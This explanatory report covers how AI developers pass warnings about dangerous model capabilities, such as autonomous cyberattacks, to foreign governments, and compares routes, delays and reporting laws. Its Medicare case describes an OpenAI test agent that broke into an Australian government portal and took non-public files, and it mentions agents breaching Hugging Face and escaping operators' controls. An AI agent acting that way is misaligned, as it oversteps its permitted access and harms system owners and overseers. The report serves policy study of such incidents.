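# How AI developers pass warnings about dangerous capabilities to governments

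## What can a developer know that other governments need to hear?

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December 2026 three US agencies announced that several AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies did not name the companies or describe the discoveries. Encryption scrambles data so that outsiders cannot read it. Banks, ministries and phone makers worldwide rely on much the same methods, so the news concerned many other governments too.

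A *developer*, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models, may be the first to learn that a model has a *dangerous capability*, an ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help. The developer would naturally report this to its *home government*, the government of the country where it is based. But the harm can occur in any country. A *recipient government* is any government that a warning is meant to prompt to act, and it may be a foreign one with little reason to trust an American or Chinese company.

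### How a developer finds out

Most findings start with the developer's own tests. In red-teaming, staff try to get a model to do harmful things under controlled conditions and record how far it gets. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its testers' findings on a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. When a user directed it to, the model could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which the software's own makers do not yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser.

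A capability can also turn up in the course of research, on a model that nobody outside the company has used. Two days before the encryption warning, Anthropic published papers in which an internal version of Claude had found new ways for a future quantum computer to attack some recent encryption standards, a result that Martin (2026) covered in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. (The warning concerned a different discovery, according to an unnamed US official in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.)

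Outside testers are another source, and the most important are the *AI security institutes*, government bodies that test advanced models. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI had early access to Mythos Preview. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* stresses that AISI could compare the model with older ones on equal terms because it has run the same kinds of cyber test since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already moving fast. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of expert-level "capture-the-flag" challenges, which are hacking exercises with a hidden target, and was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. As The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can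 autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes, the network had no defenders and no security monitoring, so the result does not show how the model would fare against a well-run one.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, April 2025) pointed out that the British and American institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track the models that developers were using in-house. To the extent that this is still true, a developer can know about a capability for months before any government does.

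The remaining two channels are available only once a model is in use. The developer may investigate after something goes wrong, or its staff may notice in the logs that a customer is misusing the model. A company that serves its models over the internet can see the requests it receives. If it publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it, it can't see the requests made to copies that other people run.

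### Five kinds of information

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts what developers could report about risk into safety assessments, incidents and evidence of dangerous capabilities. For warnings that have to reach foreign governments, it helps to use slightly narrower categories: test results, specific weaknesses, incidents, evidence of misuse, and forecasts. These have different users and go out of date at different speeds. The speeds are rough judgements, except for test results, where figures exist.

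A *test result* is a measurement of what a model did on a set task under set conditions, like AISI's three successes in ten. A national cyber agency can use it to judge how much stronger attackers may soon become, and a regulator can use it to decide whether to demand safeguards. It does not identify a specific vulnerability to fix, and it goes out of date within months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even that. A quantity that doubles every eight months grows by a factor of about 2.8 in a year, whereas at 4.7 months it grows almost sixfold. A ministry that plans around last year's test is therefore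 preparing for a much weaker attacker than the one it will meet, and more so if the 2026 jump is the new trend, which AISI could not yet tell.

A *specific weakness* is a flaw that a model has found in something other people use. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day flaws within a few weeks, many of them critical. Software maintainers are best placed to act on such flaws. Governments also matter because they are large users of the software and their cyber agencies can press others to install the patch. Security researchers practise *coordinated disclosure*, which means telling those who can repair a weakness before telling the public. Anthropic held back the details because more than 99 percent of the flaws had no patch when it published. Attackers can use knowledge of a flaw until users install the patch, after which it is of little use to anyone.

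Flaws in encryption keep their value far longer. Replacing an encryption standard means changing hardware and software everywhere, and American and British officials have set the start of 2031 as the goal for the current changeover, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. An adversary can store encrypted traffic until there is a way to read it. Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam said in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that what matters is how long the data has to stay secret. That may be a few years for a card payment and several decades for a diplomatic cable.

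A developer may know about an *incident*, in which harm has happened or nearly happened. Kolt and colleagues' definition includes deaths, serious injuries, damage to critical infrastructure, breaches of computer security and near misses. The operator of the affected system and the national response team need to hear within hours or days, while they can still contain the damage. Later, regulators and other developers can learn from the report. Outsiders are least likely to see the near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection set up by the Partnership on AI, held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, but it covered only tangible harms from systems already in use. It would not have included a model that nearly caused serious harm inside a company's own network.

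*Evidence of misuse* is what a customer leaves behind, such as accounts, payments and patterns of requests. Police and intelligence services can act on it, and so can other developers, whose models the same people may try next. It probably loses its value within days or weeks, since a culprit who notices the attention can drop the accounts and open new ones. Culprit and victim often live in different countries, so the government that could make an arrest may not be the one the developer normally talks to. A possible example is an advisory of 8 September 2026 on Chinese AI companies that were "distilling" American models on an industrial scale. It appears in *News & Highlights* (2026) from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking and signals intelligence service. Distilling a model means training another one on its answers. Doing this at scale takes a huge number of queries,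 which the target company would see, so some of the evidence probably came from developers' logs, though this is an inference.

The last of the five is the *forecast*, a claim about what models will be able to do, or about how soon others will have what one developer has now. Legislators, budget planners and technical standards bodies use forecasts because their measures take years. In 2025, for instance, Clymer and colleagues extended a trend line and projected that AI agents might finish a full working week's worth of software engineering by early 2027. Anthropic's papers on quantum attacks also worked mainly as a forecast. The company said they had no practical consequences for today's security but lowered its long-term confidence in part of the mathematics behind the new standards, which would matter to someone choosing encryption for a satellite or a passport chip. A forecast can stay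 useful for years, but it is the hardest of the five to check, because the listener can only compare it with events after the time to prepare has gone.

One discovery can yield several kinds of information. Mythos Preview gave its developer test results, a list of thousands of specific weaknesses, and reason to expect that other developers' models would soon find such weaknesses too. A government that received only the list would patch the weaknesses and might think the problem was solved. If it received only the test results, it would know it had a problem but not what to fix.

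### Why the home government may not be enough

Clymer and colleagues recommended that developers rapidly disclose potentially catastrophic risks to their home governments. The recommendation does not extend to other governments, even though the group came from American, Chinese and Canadian institutions, among others. But their reasoning applies to other governments too. They worried about "adaptation lag", in which safety measures fall behind fast-changing capabilities, and argued that the protection a society can arrange depends on the time between disclosure to governments and the spread of the capability to malicious or careless actors. The capability spreads at the same time for everyone. If criminals will have it in nine months, a government told today has nine months to prepare, and a neighbour told six months from now has three.

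The neighbour needs that time because it runs the same software. A flaw in a major browser affects every country that uses it, and an attacker who can no longer get into American hospitals can turn to Portuguese ones. Some measures also work only if several states take them. Two ministries in different countries can exchange messages under a new encryption standard only when both have installed it. Limits on who may use a dangerous model lose most of their effect if a developer elsewhere sells an equivalent one without limits.

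There is a fair case against telling every government, because each additional recipient is another place from which the information can leak, and many governments could do little with a technical report. Kolt and colleagues listed four qualities that a government body needs to receive this material: it must be able to keep secrets, understand what it reads, have the staff and legal authority to respond, and be independent enough to do so impartially. They wrote that governments still had to develop this combination. Few states have anything like AISI. But a government without a testing laboratory can still order its hospitals to install a patch, and for that it needs a short instruction and a deadline. It is therefore sensible to match the kind of information to the recipient. A foreign government may need much less information than the home government does, but need it just as early.

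### The developer as intermediary

An *intermediary* is a party that carries information from its source to a government that could act on it. A developer can do this in two ways. It can report its own finding, as the unnamed companies did when they took their discoveries about encryption to the US government, or it can pass a government's warning on to others. According to The National's *US tech companies call for adoption of advanced encryption* (2026), on the night of the December announcement OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other technology companies publicly urged organisations to adopt stronger encryption "as soon as possible" and offered to help "organizations and governments" with the change. A foreign official who had missed the NSA's notice could have learned of it from them.

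When a company reports its own finding to a government, the government has to judge whether the company measured properly and whether it gains by sounding alarming. If the company is passing on another government's warning, the recipient also has to judge that government and work out whether the two sources are independent. In the December case, some of the companies that endorsed the warning may also have supplied the findings behind it, so their endorsement was not necessarily a second opinion.

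### From finding to action

In either role, the information has to pass through five stages to be useful, and it can fail at any of them: finding, assessment, message, the recipient's judgement, and action. The finding stage fails if nobody runs the right test, or if the company starts using the model internally before anyone has checked it.

Assessment means deciding how serious the finding is and for whom. The developer does this first, and an AI security institute may repeat it independently. When AISI assessed Mythos Preview, it set out to establish whether the model was a marked advance in cyber capability and where the risk lay, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

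Somebody then has to decide how much detail to put in the message. The recipient needs enough to know what to do, but too much can give the capability to anyone who intercepts the message. Plain wording also matters. On the same day in December, the NSA called the threat to encryption "significant" while a joint statement it had co-signed found no "immediate and widespread" threat. Reuters, in a report carried by The National, could not reconcile the two.

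Foreign governments differ most from the home government in how they judge a warning. They usually have no access to the model and no legal authority over the company, and they may suspect that the home government influenced the text.

Even if a government believes a warning, someone must have the authority to order a patch, restrict a model or bring forward a deadline. Clymer and colleagues thought that governments might need new legal powers to intervene quickly enough. Without such powers, a government that fully accepts a warning is practically no better off than if it had never received it.

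## By what routes does a developer's finding reach other governments?

A developer that wants to share a finding with foreign governments can tell its home government and rely on it to inform allies. It can also contact a foreign institute or regulator directly, address an international body, work through outside experts and other companies, or publish the finding. The choice affects who checks the finding before foreign governments receive it and how much detail they get.

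### Through the home government to its allies

On this route the developer gives its home government test results and sometimes access to the model. Officials there assess the finding and decide which allies to tell and how much to share. The allies then advise their own ministries and companies.

The Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a statement on 22 June 2026 that probably came about in this way. Their intelligence agencies have shared intercepted communications for decades, so they already had secure lines and common rules for handling secrets when they needed to discuss AI models. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* reported that US intelligence agencies had early access to Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic employees were working with the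 NSA. The NSA's head of cyber security was one of the six officials who signed the statement. It is still an inference that a developer's findings informed the statement, and the British signatory had another possible source, since AISI had tested Mythos Preview itself.

*The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, is addressed to business leaders. The agencies warn that the most advanced models will change both attack and defence within months, and they tell companies to take unnecessary systems off the internet, patch faster, deal with unsupported software, restrict access rights and rehearse for breaches. They concede that these actions "are not new". They name no developer or model and cite no test result. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, is a little more specific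 and ties the warning to AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and scale.

A hospital manager in Lisbon can follow the advice to patch faster without knowing which model is dangerous. The warning is much less useful to Portugal's cyber agency, which cannot tell whether the five governments had seen something new in June or were repeating what Anthropic had published in April. Any details that would settle the question probably stayed among the five, since by long custom a country that receives intelligence does not pass it on without the supplier's consent.

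This route can fail if the home government decides to tell nobody, or if it describes the finding to allies too generally for them to check it. According to The Decoder, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shortly before the June statement. That ban may have kept allied agencies from running their own tests.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

The route can also fail before any ally is involved, if the company does not know which office to call or the office does not know how to respond. In June 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a detailed plan to prevent this, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, after interviewing 66 experts. It adapts the way security researchers disclose software flaws. A "dual-use" capability is roughly what this report calls a dangerous one, but the term also conveys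 that defenders may be able to use it. The plan aims to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes widely known or available.

*Finders*, the people who discover a dangerous capability, may be the developer's own staff, evaluators under contract, independent researchers or government testers. They report to a *coordinator*, an office that collects reports, sorts them and sends them on. Ideally it would sit inside the US government, with legal protection for those who report. Under the plan, it would cost about $8 million a year for 15 staff, who would handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. A report would identify the model and describe the tests, the results and the company's safeguards. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, because a thief could use them to build a competing system.

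The next step is *triage*, which means deciding how urgent a report is and who should have it. Under the plan, this step would adapt a method that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses for software flaws. Analysts grade a few attributes, such as how easily somebody could exploit the flaw and how much the public would suffer, and the combined grades determine an instruction on a scale from "track" to "act". Everyone involved has to agree beforehand on what the grades mean, because one official might take "high" to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

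*Defenders* are those who can reduce the harm, including government agencies, AI companies, cloud providers, and firms that make DNA to order. The plan sorts them into working groups by type of risk, each under a lead agency. CISA would lead on cyberattacks and the health department on biological weapons. The most serious cases would go to the President and the National Security Council.

In the plan's invented example, a company finds partway through training that its model can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without help. It tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA repeats the test and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Federal agencies and the company then use the model to find weaknesses in American infrastructure so that operators can patch them. A year later, a rival state has an equally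 capable model, and its attacks on the United States achieve very little.

That was a good guess at the problem two years before Mythos Preview. But every defender in the example is American, even though it begins with a risk to "the US and other nations". Foreign governments come up mainly in a list of possible responses, where the US government might inform its Five Eyes partners, individual countries or the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The plan was deliberately limited to US companies, law and government, and left other jurisdictions to later work.

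Some parts of a system for sharing such findings now exist, but they are separate. In 2024 American developers had to report certain test results to the Commerce Department under an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Later that year the department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. The White House's AI Action Plan also called for a centre where companies and agencies could share information on AI security threats. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, announced an agreement under which its members tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. None of these arrangements seems to include deciding which foreign governments should be told about a finding.

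### Straight to a foreign institute or regulator

A developer can skip its home government and deal with a foreign one directly. Developers do this with Britain's AISI by giving it access to a model, usually before release. At the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, companies agreed to allow such testing. AISI's staff run their own tests, and the institute publishes some of the results, as it did for Mythos Preview. This route offers the best check on a developer's finding because officials of the recipient government work with the model themselves. Its main weakness is that access is voluntary, so a developer can provide it late, offer a restricted version or refuse.

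The results also tend to stop at the first government that gets them. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a procedure for deciding what the British and American institutes should pass on to the international network of such institutes. Under this procedure, the institutes check whether useful information contains company secrets or other sensitive material, and whether a leak would help somebody build more capable models or misuse existing ones. If neither is true, they should share it by default, as with testing standards and definitions of incidents. They should decide doubtful cases, such as forecasts of future capabilities, one at a time. If either is true, they should keep the information from the network, though they might still give it to a trusted ally.

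Test results from before a model's release fall into this last group. Thurnherr puts them there because neither institute could count on forcing companies to cooperate, and a developer that feared its results would reach competitors might stop providing them. The argument is reasonable, but it means that most governments get the results most valuable as warnings last. She expected the balance to shift if the institutes gained stronger legal powers.

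The European Union's AI Office works more like a regulator. It is part of the European Commission and supervises makers of general-purpose models, who send it written risk assessments and incident reports. A developer can therefore inform one authority that acts for 27 countries instead of contacting each government separately. The Commission can also demand access to a model and test it, but the Office usually relies on what the company has written. Its powers cover models on the European market, so it may hear little about a model that a developer keeps in-house.

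### How OpenAI's message to Australia went astray

AISI and the AI Office expect developers to contact them. In 2026 OpenAI had to contact a foreign agency that did not expect to hear from developers, and the message took months to reach the people who needed it.

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed what followed from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, the agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August,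 after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal.

The email explained that the model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, listed what the model had done there, reported no evidence that it had reached patient records, and offered a briefing. But OpenAI sent it to an address for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox only once a day, and the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, said it was prone to hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Almost 36 hours passed before anyone began to deal with the message. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute were told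 on 19 September. The agency's security chief explained that his team had concentrated first on verifying and fixing the problem.

News of the breach took 93 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice what its agent had done and at least another 29 to send the email. The news then took nine days to move through the Australian government.

The first and longest delay was a failure of monitoring, so a better contact address would not have shortened it. The 29-day delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company has good reason to check its facts before it alarms a foreign government, but here the owner of the hacked server had logs that could have helped, and its portal stayed open to the same attack in the meantime.

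OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said that the company would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them up to date, and that it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, had complained that OpenAI's incident report was not timely, complete or properly addressed, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Judging by the text of the email, incompleteness was the least serious of these problems.

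Australia had an AI institute, a national cyber coordinator and a 24-hour security centre at Services Australia, but OpenAI's message reached none of them directly. No single office had the job of receiving it and alerting the others. The 2024 proposal gives that job to its coordinator, and the Australian case suggests that recipient governments need such a coordinator as much as the developer's home government does.

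### Before an international body

On 23 September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting that France convened. The council also heard from Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI.

The AI leaders at the UN meeting mostly gave general warnings and asked for better systems for handling risks. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, has the fullest account of their requests. Altman wanted secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share new vulnerabilities and threats. His own company had lacked that kind of channel two weeks earlier. Amodei proposed common testing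 standards and a notification system for AI incidents that matter to global security. Bengio asked for an agreed definition of an incident and a shared way to report one. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* noted that Australia's Prime Minister told reporters in New York about the Medicare breach on the day of the meeting.

The Council gives a speaker enormous reach, but it has no laboratory that could check what a company tells it. An open session is also the wrong place to describe a particular weakness, since attackers can listen too. Action is harder still, because any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that the Council should concentrate on sharing best practices and leave a "global regulatory scheme" alone. The meeting ended without an international agreement, according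 to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. (Washington and Beijing were meanwhile discussing a notification system of their own, as The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported.)

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already addressed the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. He said that companies could not be trusted to guarantee the safety of their systems and that the most useful step was to develop ways of testing them (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can’t be trusted*). Three years later, Amodei was still asking for evaluation systems that would let states assess the most capable models. In the same week, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on the countries at the forefront of AI to share information about emerging safety risks, according to The Journal's *‘We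 will slow down as much as necessary’*.

A body with a narrower remit might do more with a specific finding. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the main economies. If a developer found a flaw in software that banks rely on, the board's members could discuss it privately and their supervisors could press banks to fix it. But most governments are not members, and bank supervisors have no authority over hospitals or power grids.

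### How the World Health Organization handles outside reports

Public health already has a procedure for a warning that does not come from a government. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, states must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of dangerous outbreaks. Article 9 also lets the WHO use reports from other sources, such as a doctor, a laboratory or a newspaper. Before acting on such a report, the WHO must assess it and then ask the state where the event is reportedly happening to verify it. The WHO may keep its source confidential only with good reason.

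Article 10 gives the state 24 hours to reply and provide whatever information it has. If the event could become an international emergency, the WHO offers to help assess it. If the state declines the offer, the WHO may still tell other countries what it knows, provided the risk is large enough to justify this.

The procedure does not guarantee speed or candour. On 31 December 2019 the WHO picked up online reports of pneumonia cases in the Chinese city of Wuhan. The next day it asked for verification from the Chinese government, which had the most to lose. The reply came on 3 January, a day late.

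Under a similar system for AI, a developer could report a finding to an international office, which would ask the home government to verify it and expect a reply within a day. Foreign governments would then not have to rely on the company's word alone. The comparison with disease is imperfect, because health officials can visit a hospital and take samples, whereas an AI model runs on a company's servers and the home government may have seen only what the company chose to show it. It is also less clear which state should verify a finding. In the Medicare case, the agent belonged to an American company and the server to the Australian government, and each side held part of the evidence. No international AI body has powers like the WHO's, and Kratsios's remarks suggest that the United States would resist creating one.

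### Through outside experts and other companies

A developer can also take a finding to people outside government who can test or act on it, such as evaluators, software makers and rival developers. They repeat the test or fix the flaw, and those with ties to governments pass the warning on. The warning can then reach governments where the developer has no contacts. A finance ministry may well trust the security staff of its country's largest bank more than it trusts a company in California.

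However, no one is responsible for the last step. A software maker that has patched its product may see no need to contact a ministry. Companies have also hesitated to share test results with one another. The 2024 proposal attributed this to fear of losing trade secrets and uncertainty over whether such exchanges would break competition law. The risk of a leak also grows with each company that joins an exchange.

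The Medicare breach came to light partly through another company. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which made the attack public. Delangue told the Security Council that Hugging Face was the "first company to publicly disclose an autonomous agent cyberattack", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). The Straits Times reported that OpenAI found the Australian breaches when it reviewed its training incidents after that attack. Without Hugging Face's disclosure, Australia might have heard much later or not at all. The disclosure helped Australia by luck, since nobody at Hugging Face could have known that an Australian agency was affected.

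### Publication

The last route is to publish the finding. Most governments have neither a testing institute nor a place in an intelligence alliance, so a published report may be the only version they see. Anyone can examine its reasoning, though few outsiders can repeat the tests without the model. A report from AISI is worth more to these governments than one from the developer, because someone other than the developer ran the tests.

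Attackers also read published reports, so timing matters. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, along with six incidents that did not include the Australian breach. Cases that affect a third party go on the company's "Slow Track", on which it intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible, according to Tom's Hardware. Such a delay is defensible because Services Australia had taken the portal offline only the evening before OpenAI published the framework, and an earlier report could have led others to the flaw.

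But the Australians did not know what OpenAI was planning. On 18 September an official in Gallagher's office, who had seen press reports about the framework, wrote to ask whether the company would announce the breach. The agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to disclose the breach without mutual consent. If the September email had proposed a publication date, the two sides could have discussed it from the start.

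According to Xinhua, Delangue suggested that companies should have to share the full traces of what an agent did, so that defenders everywhere could learn from an attack. This would help governments with capable analysts, but it might also show attackers which methods work, so the rule is better suited to flaws that have already been fixed.

The table compares the routes. Its entries are rough judgements from the cases above.

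| Route | Speed | Secrecy | Reach | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home government, then allies | Fast to the home government, possibly months to allies | High | Close allies; others see only a general public statement | Good if home agencies test the model; allies may have to take their word |
| Foreign institute or regulator | Fast where an arrangement exists; Australia waited 84 days for an email | High under an agreement | One government, or 27 through the EU | Very good at a testing institute, weaker where officials rely on documents |
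| International body | Slow | Low in open session, better in a specialised body | Nearly every government at the UN | None at the Security Council; the WHO asks the state concerned |
| Outside experts and other companies | Days to months | Falls with each added company | Depends on whom the companies know | Good if they are independent and can use the model |
| Publication | Immediate once the developer decides to publish | None | Everyone, including attackers | Open to all, but limited without the model |

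## Whom must a developer tell, and whom may it be forbidden to tell?

Some legal rules require a developer to report to particular authorities, and others forbid it to share certain details with foreigners. As of December 2026, neither EU nor US law requires a developer to warn foreign governments in general about a dangerous capability. But an American company that sells its models in Europe must report to a foreign authority, the European Commission.

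### Duties to report incidents and risks

Three laws and one voluntary scheme matter most to the leading American developers.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | A serious incident; under the Code, also a planned launch | 2 to 15 days after an incident; before launch for the risk report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets but may share with foreign regulators under an agreement |
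| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident; for large developers, also risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; every three months by default for internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, police or another suitable authority | Exempt from public-records requests; the state may inform the federal government |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours, or less if lives are in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Largely follows California |
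| US voluntary framework | None; the developer volunteers a model | Access for up to 30 days before release | Federal agencies | Nondisclosure terms, in a framework that is itself unpublished |

The European duty applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The AI Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, quotes Article 55 as requiring a report "without undue delay".

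The deadlines in days come from the Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. According to the law firm BCLP, a company that signs the Code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It has ten days to report a death and fifteen to report most other harms. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says the company must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

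The part of the Code that matters more for early warning requires signatories to send the AI Office a report before putting a model on the European market. The report must cover the systemic risks they have identified and what they have done about them. The AI Office should therefore learn of a dangerous capability found in testing even if nothing has gone wrong, though the report may arrive only shortly before launch.

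Article 78 of the Act requires officials to keep such material confidential. It also lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate protection. With such an agreement, the Commission could pass an American company's finding to Japan, for example, but would not have to.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury from a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.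 The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. This requirement covers models that a company has no plans to release, which the European rules largely do not cover. But the summaries go to an emergency office in Sacramento that has no duty to tell anyone abroad.

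The Medicare breach shows how much can fall outside these laws. No public information suggests that anyone was hurt or that OpenAI's agent deceived the company, so SB 53 probably did not require the company to tell California about it, let alone Australia.

Congress could still override the state laws. No federal statute had done so by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas including incident reporting, though one of its two sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive.

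### The federal framework that nobody outside can read

At the federal level, developers give the government access to their models voluntarily. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a framework for this. Developers can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government and developer choose together.

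The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified test of cyber capabilities. A model whose only dangerous capabilities are in biology might therefore not be covered. The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. It doesn't mention allied governments.

Officials finished the framework by the start of August but have not published it. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for its release under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found (60 pages), according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is the seven-page framework itself. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted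 partners may have early access. Because these are withheld, outsiders cannot tell whether the partners include a foreign institute. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that companies do not have to publish the results of a review or even say that they took part.

Other federal measures are voluntary too. In October the NSA, CISA and the standards agency NIST issued ten practices for incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls during training or testing. The practices include notifying "government", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, which presumably means the US government. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes an accord that six companies signed on 29 September, committing them to internal controls and outside audits. On 3 December they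 agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Hiring an auditor may make a company's findings more reliable, but it doesn't give the company a way to warn other governments.

In practice, a foreign government can count on a report only if it makes reporting a condition of selling in its market. The EU is big enough to do this. If a small country tried it alone, the developer might choose not to sell there.

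### Laws that send software flaws to the state

Rules on software flaws can give governments more specific information. Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required makers of network products to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not they have a patch. The regulations also forbid anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. If a Chinese developer's model found a flaw in a foreign company's hospital software, the developer could tell the company but not the foreign government whose hospitals use the software.

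Alibaba Cloud soon learned that the ministry expected to be told about flaws early. On 24 November 2021 one of its engineers told the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool that the foundation maintains and a vast number of programs use. This followed the normal practice of coordinated disclosure. The ministry heard of the flaw from another source on 9 December, around the time it became public. Chinese media reported later that month that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information on cyber threats. The company said it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was. The legal basis for the penalty was debatable, because Apache makes Log4j and the regulations only encourage finders other than a product's maker to report to the ministry.

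The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has imposed a narrower duty since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers, including foreign ones that sell in the EU, must report a flaw when they have reliable evidence that attackers are exploiting it. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. They must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally informs its counterparts in other member states where the product is on sale. Most of the flaws Mythos Preview found would probably not qualify, because there was no sign that attackers knew of them.

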